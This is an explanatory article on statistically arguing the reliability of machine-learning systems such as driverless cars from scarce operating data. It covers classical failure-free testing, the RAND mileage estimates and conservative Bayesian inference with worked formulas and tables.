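# Model-based arguments for machine-learning reliability when operating data are scarce

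## Why testing alone rarely shows high reliability

Reliability engineers estimate how often a system will fail and try to show that the rate is low enough for the intended use. They have long done this for pumps, aircraft engines and conventional software, and now have to do it for machine-learning systems, such as the software that recognises pedestrians for a driverless car. These systems learn their behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Where a failure can kill, the tolerable failure rate is very low, and a system that is far too dangerous may well get through any test a company can afford without failing. Engineers therefore combine testing with a model, which is a set of mathematical assumptions about how the system fails, what it will encounter in use, how its parts fit together or how its surroundings behave.

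The result goes into a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment. A safety case breaks a broad claim into narrower ones and supports them with test records, analyses and design documents. A reliability figure for one component matters because analysts combine it with the figures for others. Ashmore (2014), in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, gives an example from defence engineering. A piece of software and a mechanical part back each other up, and the mechanical part has a failure rate of one in 100. A third component, which has no backup, has a rate of one in 100,000. If analysts enter an implausibly low rate for the software, they will conclude that the third component dominates the risk and spend their effort there. If they can justify only one in 100 for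 the software, the pair fails together about once in 10,000 (assuming that the two fail independently), which is ten times as often as the third component, so the effort should go to the pair instead.

### Counting failure-free trials

The failure probability, p, is the chance that the system fails on one use, such as one classification, one demand on an emergency shutdown system or one mile of driving. It depends on the conditions of use. A detector might miss one pedestrian in a million by day and one in a thousand in fog, so its overall failure probability depends on how much of its driving the car does in fog. Engineers describe these conditions with an operational profile, the probability distribution of the inputs and conditions that a system meets in real use. The value of p is an average over that profile.

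Ashmore pictures an urn full of balls. Each ball is one possible input, and the mix of balls matches the operational profile. A tester draws a ball, runs the system on that input and checks the answer. If a fraction p of the balls cause failures, a single draw passes with probability 1 − p. If the trials are also independent, so that the outcome of one test does not change the probability of failure on the next, n draws all pass with probability

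(1 − p)^n.

A record of n tests or miles without a failure of the kind in question is failure-free evidence. It counts against the possibility of a bad system to the extent that a bad system would have been unlikely to produce it. The tester picks a bound p and a confidence level c, and asks for enough trials that a system exactly as bad as the bound would pass them all with probability only 1 − c. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 1 − c and taking logarithms gives

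n = ln(1 − c) / ln(1 − p).

To show with 95% confidence that a system's failure probability is at most one in a thousand, a tester needs 2,995 trials without a failure, which is ln(0.05)/ln(0.999) rounded up. For a small failure probability p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so a bound of p at 95% confidence requires about 3/p failure-free trials. A bound ten times tighter therefore takes ten times as many trials, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds only about half as many again. If one failure occurs during the test, the tester can still support the claim at 95% confidence, but needs about 4.74/p trials instead of 3/p.

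Testing is feasible for moderate reliability targets. Ashmore calculates that bounding the probability of failure at one in a million, with 99% confidence, takes 4.61 million passed tests. His automated set-up ran 320 test cases a second on one processor core, so this would take about four hours. However, the tests must follow the operational profile, the test hardware must behave like the real hardware, and the tester needs an oracle, an automatic way to decide whether each answer was right.

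### Two meanings of confidence

The 95% in the calculation above is classical confidence, which means that a system worse than the bound would have had at most a 5% chance of passing the test. Readers of safety claims often misread it as a 95% chance that the system is better than the bound. That chance is Bayesian confidence, the probability that the failure probability lies below the bound, given prior evidence and the test results. To calculate it, an assessor must first supply a prior, a probability distribution that expresses what they believe about the failure probability before the tests, and then update it with the results using Bayes' theorem. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) stresses that the two kinds of confidence have radically different meanings, even though decision-makers act on either.

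Classical confidence in a system can differ widely from the probability that the system is good. Suppose, as an invented example, that some of a developer's systems are good and fail once in 100,000 uses, while the rest are bad and fail once in a thousand. One system passes 2,995 tests without a failure. A good system has a 97% chance of doing this, and a bad one has a 5% chance. If 90% of the developer's systems are good, the probability that this one is good is 99.4% by Bayes' theorem. If only 1% are good, the probability is 16%. The classical confidence is 95% in both cases because the test results are the same.

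Bayesian confidence answers the question that a regulator actually has, but only for someone who can defend the prior. With thousands of recorded failures the prior hardly matters, since the data swamp it. With few failures or none, as Zhao and colleagues point out, the conclusion is very sensitive to it, and an assessor who picks a convenient mathematical curve may slip in beliefs that nobody holds. (Conservative Bayesian inference, which they develop, asks for only part of a prior and takes the worst case over the rest.)

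### Millions of miles and billions of hours

The best-known application of the formula concerns driverless cars. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far a fleet would have to drive without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that its death rate was no higher. With p = 0.0000000109 per mile, n is about 275 million miles, which would take a hundred cars 12.5 years of driving day and night at 25 miles an hour.

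That is the most favourable case, because it assumes that nobody dies. Estimating a fatality rate to within 20% takes about 96 deaths, (1.96/0.2)², which would take 8.8 billion miles to accumulate at the human rate. Safer cars would have fewer deaths per mile, so they would need even more driving. Showing that cars are 20% safer than human drivers, with an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, takes about 11 billion miles, or some 500 years for the same hundred cars. Showing a 5% improvement would take 215 billion miles. Injury rates take far less driving to test because injuries are more common. Americans reported 77 per 100 million miles in 2013, and 3.9 million injury-free miles would be enough to show that the cars match that rate.

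Kalra and Paddock also warned that the human benchmark changes over time. The rate was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994. After 2013 it rose above that year's figure, then fell again. Truck News' *US traffic deaths decline again in 2025* (2026) gives federal figures of 1.19 for 2024 and 1.10 for 2025, and Potter's *US Road Deaths Drop To One Of Their Lowest Levels In History* reports 1.02 for the first half of 2026. At 1.02, the failure-free requirement is about 294 million miles.

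Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, has now come close to these distances. It had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*. That total does not amount to a nearly completed RAND test, partly because the miles were not free of deaths. *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* (2026), from a Tucson news site, describes a September 2025 crash in which a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell and died when another car hit him. Whether that is a failure of the Waymo car depends on a definition that testers must fix before they start counting. If it is the only failure that counts, the requirement at the 2013 rate rises from 275 million miles to about 435 million. The operational profiles also differ, since Waymo's figures come from city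 streets in five metropolitan areas and the national rate covers every kind of road. Clubic notes that the company does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately.

The record on injuries is much stronger. Waymo claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. Researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found 81% fewer per mile in a separate study of 50 million miles driven between 2021 and 2024. Critics quoted in Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the human fleet includes old cars and distracted drivers, so part of the gap may reflect automatic emergency braking more than the driving software. Even so, the cars did eventually drive enough to give a statistical answer on injuries, but most of the evidence came after they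 had begun to carry passengers, too late to help a regulator who must decide beforehand.

Aviation sets much stricter targets. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a typical flight-control requirement, a probability of failure of one in a billion over a ten-hour mission. If failures arrive at a constant rate, that corresponds to an average of ten billion hours between failures. Butler and Finelli calculated that a laboratory would expect to wait 1,141,550 years for a single failure when testing one copy of the system, and 114 years when testing 10,000 copies. Budgets for such equipment rarely cover more than ten copies. A good estimate would take even longer, because it requires far more than one failure.

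Extrapolating from the repair of bugs does not shorten testing enough to show very high reliability. Testers run a program until it fails, correct the fault and continue, and a reliability growth model fits a curve to the falling failure rate. In one experiment, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth, roughly a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A flight-control program that handles ten inputs a second would need a failure probability of about 3 in 10^15 per input. Even on the generous assumption that the line continues that far down, the program would reach the target only after 23 repairs, and finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years.

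The argument has an exception when a system receives few inputs in a mission and each can be tested quickly. If a system received one input a month and a tester could run each input in a tenth of a second, sixteen days of testing would match the million years above. Butler and Finelli thought this of little use for flight control, where inputs arrive many times a second. But an emergency shutdown system that acts only on rare demands is, for this reason, a far more promising subject for statistical testing than a system that steers continuously.

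### What other evidence can add

Nobody certifies an aircraft on test hours alone. Engineers also consider how the developers worked, how similar products behaved and what their own analyses of the design found. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini examined the value of such evidence in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). Their paper and Butler and Finelli's remain the standard statements of the problem.

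A Bayesian argument starts with an assessor who has no prior view about the failure rate λ and treats every value as equally plausible. After t hours without failure, Bayes' theorem gives λ the probability density t·e^(−λt). The chance of surviving a further s hours is the average of e^(−λs) over that density, which is t/(t + s). When s equals t, this is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failing has, for this assessor, an even chance of running for another thousand. For the chance of failure in the next ten hours to be one in a billion, t has to be about ten billion hours, which matches the NASA figure.

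Drawing a stronger conclusion from a shorter test therefore requires a stronger belief beforehand. Littlewood and Strigini examined what might support such a belief, including reliability growth, models of redundant structure and a record of good engineering practice. They concluded that combining sources can raise the level of reliability that assessors can validate, but not by enough to reach the most extreme targets. One difficulty is that, although a careful development process surely helps, engineers could know how much it helps at one failure in a billion hours only if they had measured the failure rates of earlier systems at that level. Butler and Finelli similarly argue that experiments can compare development methods only where failures are frequent enough to observe.

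The outlook is better for intermediate targets. Zhao and colleagues, who revisited the question for driverless cars, accept that some requirements will remain impossible to verify. For other requirements, they find that prior knowledge helps substantially, provided that the design gives good grounds to expect safety before road testing starts. The case for reliability then depends on justifying those grounds.

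### What machine learning changes

Much of the prior evidence for conventional software comes from comparing it with a specification. A specification for a braking controller can list the required output for every combination of speed and pedal pressure, and engineers can review, test or mathematically prove the code against it. No one can write the equivalent for a pedestrian detector, because no one can define in pixel values what a pedestrian looks like, so developers supply labelled examples instead. Zhao and colleagues describe machine learning as precluding most of the established methods of gaining assurance, which makes the reliability argument depend more on operational testing. The lack of a specification also makes testing harder, because a team testing a detector often has to pay people to judge the images, whereas Ashmore's oracle was a formal specification that a computer could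 execute.

Testing every possible input is also infeasible when the inputs are images. Ashmore estimated that a modest 32-core computer could, within a day, try every input to a program that takes three 8-bit numbers and three on-off flags, or 27 bits in total. But a small grey image of 32 by 32 pixels, with 8 bits per pixel, has 8,192 bits, and the number of possible images has more than 2,400 digits. The 3/p rule requires the same number of sampled tests however many inputs are possible, but it holds only if the sample follows the operational profile. With images, it is hard to tell whether a test set omits a rare condition in which the system usually fails.

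The formula assumes one system with one failure probability, but developers of machine-learning products change their systems often. Strictly, a retrained network is a new system with no record of failure-free miles. Waymo added about 50 million miles in the second quarter of 2026. At that pace, driving another 275 million miles for each new version would take the whole fleet more than sixteen months, and the company would presumably have replaced the version under test by then. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a constant rate may still serve as a first approximation if most accidents are prevented by a simpler safety monitor, a separate component that checks the machine-learning component and can override it. The overall rate may then change little when the learned component changes. They add that this is not guaranteed, since retraining also changes which errors the monitor has to catch.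 Moving to another country raises a similar problem even when the software stays the same.

### Where a model can stand in for data

Kalra and Paddock concluded by listing ways to supplement road tests, including simulation, accelerated testing and mathematical modelling, but cautioned that uncertainty would remain even with all of them. Such models appear at five points in the argument for reliability.

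- The failure rate itself can have a model, in the form of a prior. Experience with earlier versions or the verification of a safety monitor may justify the belief that developers have probably met their goal, and a short test then has less left to prove. An unjustified prior will pass straight through into the conclusion.
- Engineers can model the inputs. They measure how often the system fails in each kind of situation, such as night, rain or a crowded junction, and weight the results by an estimate of how often each will occur. The answer can be no better than that estimate.
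- A model of the system's structure lets them test components separately and calculate how often errors would combine into a failure of the whole. Such calculations turn on whether redundant channels fail independently of one another.
- A simulator replaces the surroundings. It can produce far more miles than a road fleet: by 2020 Waymo had simulated more than 10 billion, against some 20 million on public roads. What those miles are worth depends on the simulation gap, the difference between how the system behaves in the simulator and how it behaves in the real world.
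- Finally, engineers can model severity. Hard braking and near misses are common enough to count, and a statistical curve fitted to them extends into the tail, where the collisions lie. The extrapolation assumes that severe events arise in the same way as mild ones, which may fail for a crash in which the car never detected the pedestrian and so never braked.

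## Conservative Bayesian inference from prior evidence and few failures

To calculate Bayesian confidence, an assessor needs a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every range of failure probabilities, however narrow. Few engineers have such detailed beliefs about a new driverless car, so many use a standard distribution that looks neutral.

### What a standard prior assumes

The simplest choice is the uniform prior, under which every failure probability between 0 and 1 is equally plausible. American nuclear regulatory guidance suggests the Jeffreys prior, among others. It puts more weight near 0 and 1, and statisticians value it because it gives the same answer whichever scale they use for the failure probability.

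Taken literally, the uniform and Jeffreys priors are both absurd for a car. Someone who held the uniform prior would see a 50% chance that the car kills somebody on more than half the miles it drives, and would put the odds against its matching human drivers at about 92 million to one. Under the Jeffreys prior those odds are about 15,000 to one. This does little harm, because a few thousand miles without a death are enough to make such high fatality rates very improbable. The problem is the prior's shape near zero, where a short record without failures can hardly distinguish one rate from another. With the uniform prior, an assessor needs 275 million miles without a death to be 95% confident that the cars match the human fatality rate of 2013, the same as under the classical formula to within a mile. With the Jeffreys prior, the assessor needs about 176 million, roughly 100 million fewer,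 although neither prior is based on any evidence about cars.

In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) measured how much of a conclusion can come from the shape of the prior alone. They considered software that acts only on demand, such as a nuclear shutdown system, and three claims about its future, one of them a 99% chance of handling the next 46 demands correctly. Under the uniform prior, 4,602 failure-free demands are enough to support each claim. They then kept only that prior's probabilities that the failure rate lies in a very low, a middle or a high range, and assumed the least favourable distribution within each range. The requirement rose to between about 39,000 and 52,000 demands, depending on the claim and on where they drew the boundaries. The uniform prior's smooth shape within the ranges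 had therefore replaced roughly nine-tenths of the testing, and an assessor who chose that prior for convenience would have no evidence for that shape.

### Deriving the worst case

Conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) avoids the problem by requiring only a partial description of the assessor's prior beliefs. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Robots Deployed in Extreme Environments* (2018) gives an example of a belief an assessor might defend: 90% confidence that a robot in a certain unsafe state has less than a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophic failure. The assessor does not specify how the 90% is distributed below 1 in 1,000, or how the other 10% is distributed above it.

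For driverless cars, Zhao and colleagues use three numbers. The engineering goal, ε, is the failure probability the developers aimed for, which might be a hundredth of the human rate. The prior confidence, θ, is the probability, before road testing, that the developers have met this goal. The third is a lower limit on the failure probability, which exists because tyres burst and engines fail however good the software is. Zhao and colleagues set this limit at one in 10^15 per mile.

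Infinitely many complete priors fit these statements. To claim that the failure probability is at most some bound p, the assessor has to report the lowest confidence in that claim that any of them would give. The prior that gives this lowest confidence has no weight between ε and p, because weight there supports the claim and can be moved to just above p, where it counts against the claim, without contradicting the assessor's statements. A total weight of θ must stay at or below ε. The worst case places all of it at ε, the value in that range where a failure-free record is least likely. The remaining weight, 1 − θ, goes just above p because, among failure probabilities above p, a failure-free record is most likely there.

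The worst prior thus has only two points, and Bayes' theorem becomes simple. A system at ε passes n trials with probability (1 − ε)^n, and a system at p passes them with probability (1 − p)^n. The confidence after n failure-free trials is

C = θ(1 − ε)^n / [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n].

The formula is easier to read as odds. Before the test, the odds that the system is good are θ/(1 − θ). Each failure-free trial multiplies them by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), which for small probabilities is very nearly e^(p − ε). To reach a confidence c, the odds have to grow to c/(1 − c), so

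n ≈ ln[(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ)] / (p − ε).

The worst prior allows a car's fatality rate only two possible values, which nobody believes. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, argue that the assessor need not hold this prior. Someone with the same evidence could have held it, and that person's remaining doubt would have been justified. The two values also depend on the claim being assessed, so the worst prior for one claim may be too optimistic for another.

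### Miles without a fatality

Zhao and colleagues apply the formula with p set to the 2013 fatality rate for human drivers, 1.09 × 10^−8 per mile. They set the goal ε a hundred times lower, at 1.09 × 10^−10, and require 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1. If θ is 0.9, the prior odds are 9 to 1. Dividing the logarithm of 19/9, 0.747, by p − ε gives 69 million failure-free miles, a quarter of the classical 275 million. If θ is 0.1, the prior odds are 1 to 9, and the logarithm of 19 × 9 = 171 is 5.14, which gives 476 million miles.

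An assessor who thinks it equally likely that the developers have met or missed their goal needs 273 million miles, almost exactly the classical figure. CBI therefore shortens the test only for someone who already thinks success more likely than failure. The saving at θ = 0.9 is large because the assessor was already 90% confident before testing, and the 69 million miles add only five percentage points. At θ = 0.95 the assessor already has the required confidence, so the formula gives zero miles.

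If the goal lies well below the bound, it affects the required mileage far less than the confidence in it does. At θ = 0.9, aiming to be ten times safer than human drivers instead of a hundred times raises the requirement from 69 million to 76 million miles. An assessor who can defend 90% confidence in the easier goal but only 80% in the harder one should use the easier goal, because the harder one would require 144 million miles at 80% confidence.

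No amount of testing will support a bound p below ε. As p approaches ε from above, the required n grows without limit. If p is below ε, the sceptic can place the whole weight θ between the two, where the system meets its goal but violates the claim, and the worst-case confidence is zero however long the record. This is because the assessor gave no reason to think that the system would be better than its goal. Under a uniform prior, a long enough record would support any bound, but that support would come partly from belief near zero for which the assessor had no evidence. With θ at 0.9, CBI needs more miles than the classical test even for bounds above ε, if they exceed it by less than about a third. An assessor who has evidence for a tighter figure can add it as a further statement, which narrows the range of priors the sceptic can choose.

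Systems with modest reliability targets benefit in the same way, and at practical distances. In *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) assume a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles for vehicles that inspect offshore rigs. To claim one failure in 1,000 miles at 95% confidence, an assessor with θ at 0.9 needs about 830 failure-free miles, compared with 2,995 under classical inference. Driving 2,995 miles may be feasible for such a vehicle anyway, so CBI is most useful where testing is expensive but possible.

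### When a failure occurs

Researchers first developed CBI for conventional software such as nuclear protection systems, and treated only records without failures. Because cars sometimes crash, Zhao and colleagues extended the theorem to records with a few failures. The probability of k failures in n miles is proportional to x^k(1 − x)^(n − k), where x is the true failure probability. This probability is highest when x equals k/n. The worst prior still has two points, but their positions depend on where k/n falls relative to the floor, the goal and the bound.

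One death is usually enough to move the good point from the goal to the floor. A car that kills once in 10^15 miles would almost never have produced the death, so the death tells very heavily against the car being good. Solving for n now gives

n ≈ {k · ln(p/f) + ln[(c/(1 − c)) · ((1 − θ)/θ)]} / (p − f),

where f is the floor. Zhao and colleagues worked out two cases at 95% confidence and compared them with other methods. The distances are in billions of miles.

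| Deaths observed | Claimed bound p, per mile | Classical | Uniform prior | Jeffreys prior | CBI, θ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.12 × 10^−9 | 0.243 | 1.15 | 0.948 | 3.88 |
| 43 | 8.72 × 10^−9 | 4.97 | 6.40 | 6.33 | 78.9 |

The two rows contain different claims and cannot be compared. The bound is 38% of the human rate for one death and 80% for 43 deaths.

The table's classical column gives the distances at which the observed death rate equals p (one death in 243 million miles is 4.12 per billion), but a car with that record could easily have a true rate above p. The exact classical requirement after one failure is about 4.74/p, or 1.15 billion miles, which matches the result from the uniform prior. On a like-for-like comparison, CBI requires about three times as much driving after one death, not sixteen times as the table implies, and about twelve times as much after 43 deaths.

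Most of the extra distance required after one death is due to the floor. Without a death, the claim in the first row would require 186 million miles, and the floor would not affect the calculation. With one death, ln(p/f) adds 15.2 to the numerator, while the prior confidence θ adds only 0.75. Raising the floor from one in 10^15 to one in 10^12 would cut the requirement from 3.88 billion to 2.2 billion miles, whereas lowering θ from 0.9 to 0.1 would raise it only to 4.9 billion. If the floor were zero, the sceptic could suppose that every good car is perfect. A perfect car cannot fail, so a single death would permanently reduce the worst-case confidence to zero.

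The floor therefore needs its own evidence. In their 2026 paper, Salako and Muhammad suggest drawing it from earlier tests of the same system, estimates of the lowest error any classifier could achieve on the data, and published benchmarks, in which even the best pedestrian detectors have kept making mistakes. Such evidence makes it easy to believe the floor is above zero, but does not show whether it is one in 10^12 or one in 10^15. Salako and Muhammad advise an assessor unwilling to rule out lower values to reduce the floor, possibly to zero, and check how much the conclusion changes, which may be a great deal after a failure.

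Suppose that a car has driven 69 million miles without a death, which is enough to support the claim at θ = 0.9 with 95% confidence, and then kills someone. The company finds no fault in the design, attributes the death to bad luck and asks to continue testing. To restore that confidence, the car would have to drive about another 1.49 billion miles without a death, which would take Waymo's whole fleet more than seven years at its pace in the second quarter of 2026. A longer record without a death supports a stricter claim, and restoring confidence in that claim after a death usually takes more miles, up to a peak of about 66 billion. For records beyond roughly 100 billion miles, the extra distance levels off at 1/ε, which is 9.2 billion miles here. This is the average distance between deaths for a car that exactly meets its goal. Zhao and colleagues proved that this limit is the same for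 every value of θ and c.

The definition of a failure therefore matters even more than in the classical test. If one unchanged type of car had driven Waymo's 271 million miles and no death counted as a failure, the worst-case confidence that the car matches human drivers would be 99.4%, using the goal, floor and θ = 0.9 of the published example. Counting the death of the motorcyclist who ran into a Waymo car in 2025 would reduce it to about 0.002%. The drop comes mainly from the sceptic's freedom to put every good car at the floor, so it is not evidence that the cars are dangerous. But even if every good car sat exactly at the goal, the confidence with that death counted would be only 63%, because a car a hundred times safer than a human driver would have had about a 3% chance of a fatal crash over that distance.

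### Where the prior confidence can come from

The most promising source of θ is a safety monitor. A component that only has to bring the car to a safe stop can be simple enough to build without machine learning and verify by conventional methods. Zhao and colleagues propose starting with the fraction of similar systems, verified in a similar way, that later turned out to be free of safety faults. The assessor lowers that fraction somewhat to allow for doubts about the records. No record can distinguish a system without faults from one whose faults almost never cause a failure, so the assessor states confidence in a very low failure rate, ε, rather than in perfection.

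This argument still has two gaps. A monitor can meet its specification perfectly and still fail to prevent a crash that the specification did not cover, so Zhao and colleagues add the condition that the monitor must be sufficient to avoid accidents. The historical fraction is also hard to obtain at the reliability levels that matter. Learning from operation alone whether one earlier car had met a goal of 1.09 × 10^−10 deaths per mile would take about 27 billion miles without a death. Littlewood and Strigini raised the same difficulty in 1993 about the record of good engineering practice. For a goal of one failure in 10,000 miles, 30,000 miles without a failure would be enough, and a company could build up a useful record of past products.

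Zhao and colleagues expect failure-free simulated driving to increase θ, the confidence held before a car reaches the road, to the extent that the simulator is trustworthy.

Engineers might also extrapolate from past failures. In their 2019 paper, Zhao and colleagues fitted eight reliability growth models to 528 disengagements, occasions when control passed from the software to the human driver, from 51 months of Waymo's road tests. Most of the models were systematically too optimistic or too pessimistic. After the researchers corrected for these past errors, the models' predictions agreed better, and the best estimate of the median distance to the next disengagement was 7,000 to 8,000 miles. In their later study, Zhao and colleagues warn against inferring safety directly from such a trend, because the latest software update may have broken it and nobody would know until the next failure.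 They do accept the trend as a source for a prior, but to use it that way, analysts would have to remove needless interventions from the logs and add the hazards that drivers missed. They would also have to show that the models' 99% confidence statements are right about 99% of the time, which they have rarely checked.

Turning this mixture of evidence into a single number takes human judgement. Salako and Muhammad recommend formal methods of questioning experts, which American nuclear risk analysts used in the NUREG-1150 study for quantities they could not measure well. An interviewer might describe several possible failures and ask how surprised the expert would be to see each one, given the test results, the developers' competence and the record of comparable systems. These methods aim to make the judgement open to inspection and less prone to bias, since no objectively correct θ exists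 for the expert to discover. In their 2025 paper, Salako and Muhammad list how best to elicit partial priors from varied evidence among the questions that need more work.

### Evidence from the development of a neural network

A monitor does not help when the claim is about the learned component itself. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) presents a safety case for such claims. Evidence from each stage of a network's development supports an initial level of confidence, and a record of operation then raises it through conservative Bayesian inference (CBI).

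The framework measures reliability by the generalisation error, which is the failure probability per classification under another name. Zhao, Banks and colleagues divide it into three parts, each linked to a stage of development:

- The Bayes error is the error that even the best possible classifier would make, for example because two people would label the same blurred image differently. Developers estimate it when they define the task and collect the data.
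- The approximation error is the gap between that ideal classifier and the best network that the chosen architecture allows. It depends on design decisions such as the number of layers.
- The estimation error is the gap between the best network of that architecture and the one that training actually produced.

Good development should drive the last two towards zero. An assessor might then state some confidence that they are zero, leaving only the Bayes error, much as an assessor of conventional software might state some confidence that a program has no faults. This helps developers sort their evidence but does not yet give them a number. Zhao, Banks and colleagues acknowledge that linking most development activities to the size of the error remains an open problem, and that relying on expert judgement and records of similarly developed networks seems unavoidable.

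Their one numerical route uses robustness verification, in which a program proves that a network gives the same answer for every input within a set distance of a known example. In their illustration, all possible inputs lie along a line. Each verified example covers a short stretch of the line, and ε is the fraction left uncovered. If every point on the line is equally likely in use and the network classifies the examples correctly, it can fail only in the uncovered part, so its failure probability is at most ε. That conclusion depends on the verification program having no bugs and on every point in a stretch having the same true label as its example. The assessor uses 1 − θ to express doubt about such assumptions, which gives the two numbers CBI requires, ε and θ.

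This works well on a line, but images have far more dimensions. If each verified region spans a tenth of the range in every dimension, it covers a tenth of a line but only one part in 10^1024 of the space of 32-by-32 grey images. If all images were equally likely, ε would be practically 1 and the bound would be useless. Real images occupy a tiny part of that space, so a useful bound would need an operational profile that describes where they lie. Zhao, Banks and colleagues present their example as an illustration and say other profiles could replace the uniform one.

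### How far the answer depends on θ

A serious objection to CBI is that its conclusion can be no better than the prior confidence θ, because an error in θ directly affects the result. After 69 million failure-free miles, an assessor who started with a θ of 90% reports 95% confidence. If the prior evidence justified a θ of only 80%, the correct figure is 89%. For a θ of 50% it is 68%, and for 10% it is 19%. CBI is conservative about everything the assessor left unstated, but it uses θ as given.

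CBI's developers concede much of this. The 2019 paper by Zhao and colleagues calls supporting sufficiently strong priors for driverless cars "an unsolved problem", and the 2020 study says that it requires investigation. They argue that CBI removes a different source of error, the detailed beliefs that a standard prior introduces without evidence, and that it exposes gaps between the evidence and the claim. Zhao, Banks and colleagues add that every decision based on a safety case requires judging how far to trust its claims, even if nobody expresses that judgement as a number. A company that sends a car onto public roads must already be fairly confident that it is safe.

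This defence shows that the difficulty is general, but it does not make any particular value of θ credible. A company that needs a θ of 90% to pass has an incentive to arrive at that value, and a panel of its own engineers is poorly placed to resist the pressure. Salako and Muhammad call for a sensitivity analysis where several values are defensible, which the formula makes easy.

A regulator can also run the calculation backwards, starting from the miles a car has driven and solving for the prior confidence, θ, that the claim needs. In the published example, a car with 20 million failure-free miles needs a θ of 94%, and the road record has contributed almost nothing to the claim. After 100 million miles the required θ is 87%, and after 200 million it is 69%. The regulator can then assess whether the verification of the monitor and the record of earlier products justify that θ, without first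 accepting the company's estimate.

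## Using evidence from earlier versions and other places

A regulator who applies these calculations strictly restarts the count whenever a company retrains its software or enters another city, so the record for the current software in the current city is always short. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) write in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* that assessors currently either count the old record in full or discard it. Counting it in full assumes that the change did no harm, while discarding it wastes evidence that may have taken years to collect. Conservative Bayesian inference can give the old record partial credit if the assessor can say how likely it is that the new version or place is no worse than the old one.

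### Two failure probabilities instead of one

Zhao and colleagues extend the method to two unknown failure probabilities, one for the old setting and one for the new. For the old setting, the assessor states the engineering goal ε and the prior confidence θ, as before. The new input is φ, the probability that the failure probability is no higher in the new setting than in the old one. The same mathematics applies whether the software or the city has changed.

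To support a value of φ, a company might compare the weather and traffic of two cities, or test new software on a library of situations that the old version handled correctly. It might also count how often past changes that looked safe caused harm. This count is practical where failures are common, but for fatal crashes, φ is as hard to support from history as θ is.

Many joint priors fit these statements, and the one that gives the lowest confidence in the new setting has three points:

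- With probability 1 − φ, the change did harm. The old car sits at the floor, and the new car is just worse than the claimed bound p.
- With probability 1 − θ, the old car missed its goal, and both cars are just worse than the bound.
- With the remaining probability, φ + θ − 1, both cars sit exactly at the goal.

Only the last point supports the claim. After m old miles and n new miles without a failure, the worst-case confidence in the new car is G/(G + B + H), where

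G = (φ + θ − 1)(1 − ε)^(m + n),

B = (1 − θ)(1 − p)^(m + n),

H = (1 − φ)(1 − f)^m (1 − p)^n,

and f is the floor. Old miles reduce B, the weight on two bad cars, because a bad old car would probably have failed. They hardly affect H, the weight on a harmful change, because an old car at the floor almost never fails. Only driving in the new setting can reduce H. If φ is no greater than 1 − θ, nothing is left for the good point, and the worst-case confidence is zero.

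Zhao and colleagues apply this to a car that has driven 69 million miles without a death, just enough to show with 95% confidence that it matches human drivers when θ is 0.9. If φ is 1, the old miles count in full and the new version needs no new miles. If φ is 0.99, it needs about 19 million. If φ is 0.8, they report that it needs about 170 million, although their formula gives 177 million. The table shows how many million new miles without a death are needed for other values.

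| φ | No old miles | 69 million old miles | 358 million old miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 79 | 19 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 112 | 72 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 144 | 117 | 86 |
| 0.8 | 194 | 177 | 161 |

With φ at 0.8, the new version needs more than twice the 69 million miles that the old one needed, even though the old record is available and the change was probably harmless. The assessor had 90% confidence that the old car met its goal but has stated no such confidence in the new one. The worst prior gives the new car only a 70% chance of being good, and the 69 million old miles reduce the new miles required by only 17 million. An assessor who can defend 90% confidence in the new car would need fewer miles by leaving out the old evidence, unless φ is above about 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest comparing the results with and without the old evidence, but caution that discarding knowledge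 may be unwise.

### When success in the old setting counts against the new one

Old miles reduce the requirement for new miles only up to a point. With φ at 0.8, the requirement falls to a minimum of 161 million after 358 million old miles, then rises, reaching 258 million after 10 billion. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. An old car at the floor is slightly more likely than one at the goal to complete a very long record, so such a record shifts weight towards the floor. In the worst prior, an old car at the floor is always paired with a new car that violates the claim, so this shift increases the number of new miles required.

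Beyond the minimum, another 100 million old miles add only about one million miles to the requirement. With φ at 0.99, an old record of between about 93 million and 14 billion miles is enough on its own, and no fleet is likely to exceed the upper limit soon. Doubt about the change matters much more in practice, because with φ at 0.8, no amount of old driving alone can raise the worst-case confidence above 77%.

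*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) describes a second oddity, which appears when the assessor also states a prior confidence in the new version. In the paper's example, this confidence starts at 90%, drops as soon as the old version handles its first demand correctly, and takes about 10 million successful demands to recover. The drop occurs because the worst prior includes the possibility that the old version always fails and the new one meets its goal. A single success by the old version rules out this possibility, which had supported the claim.

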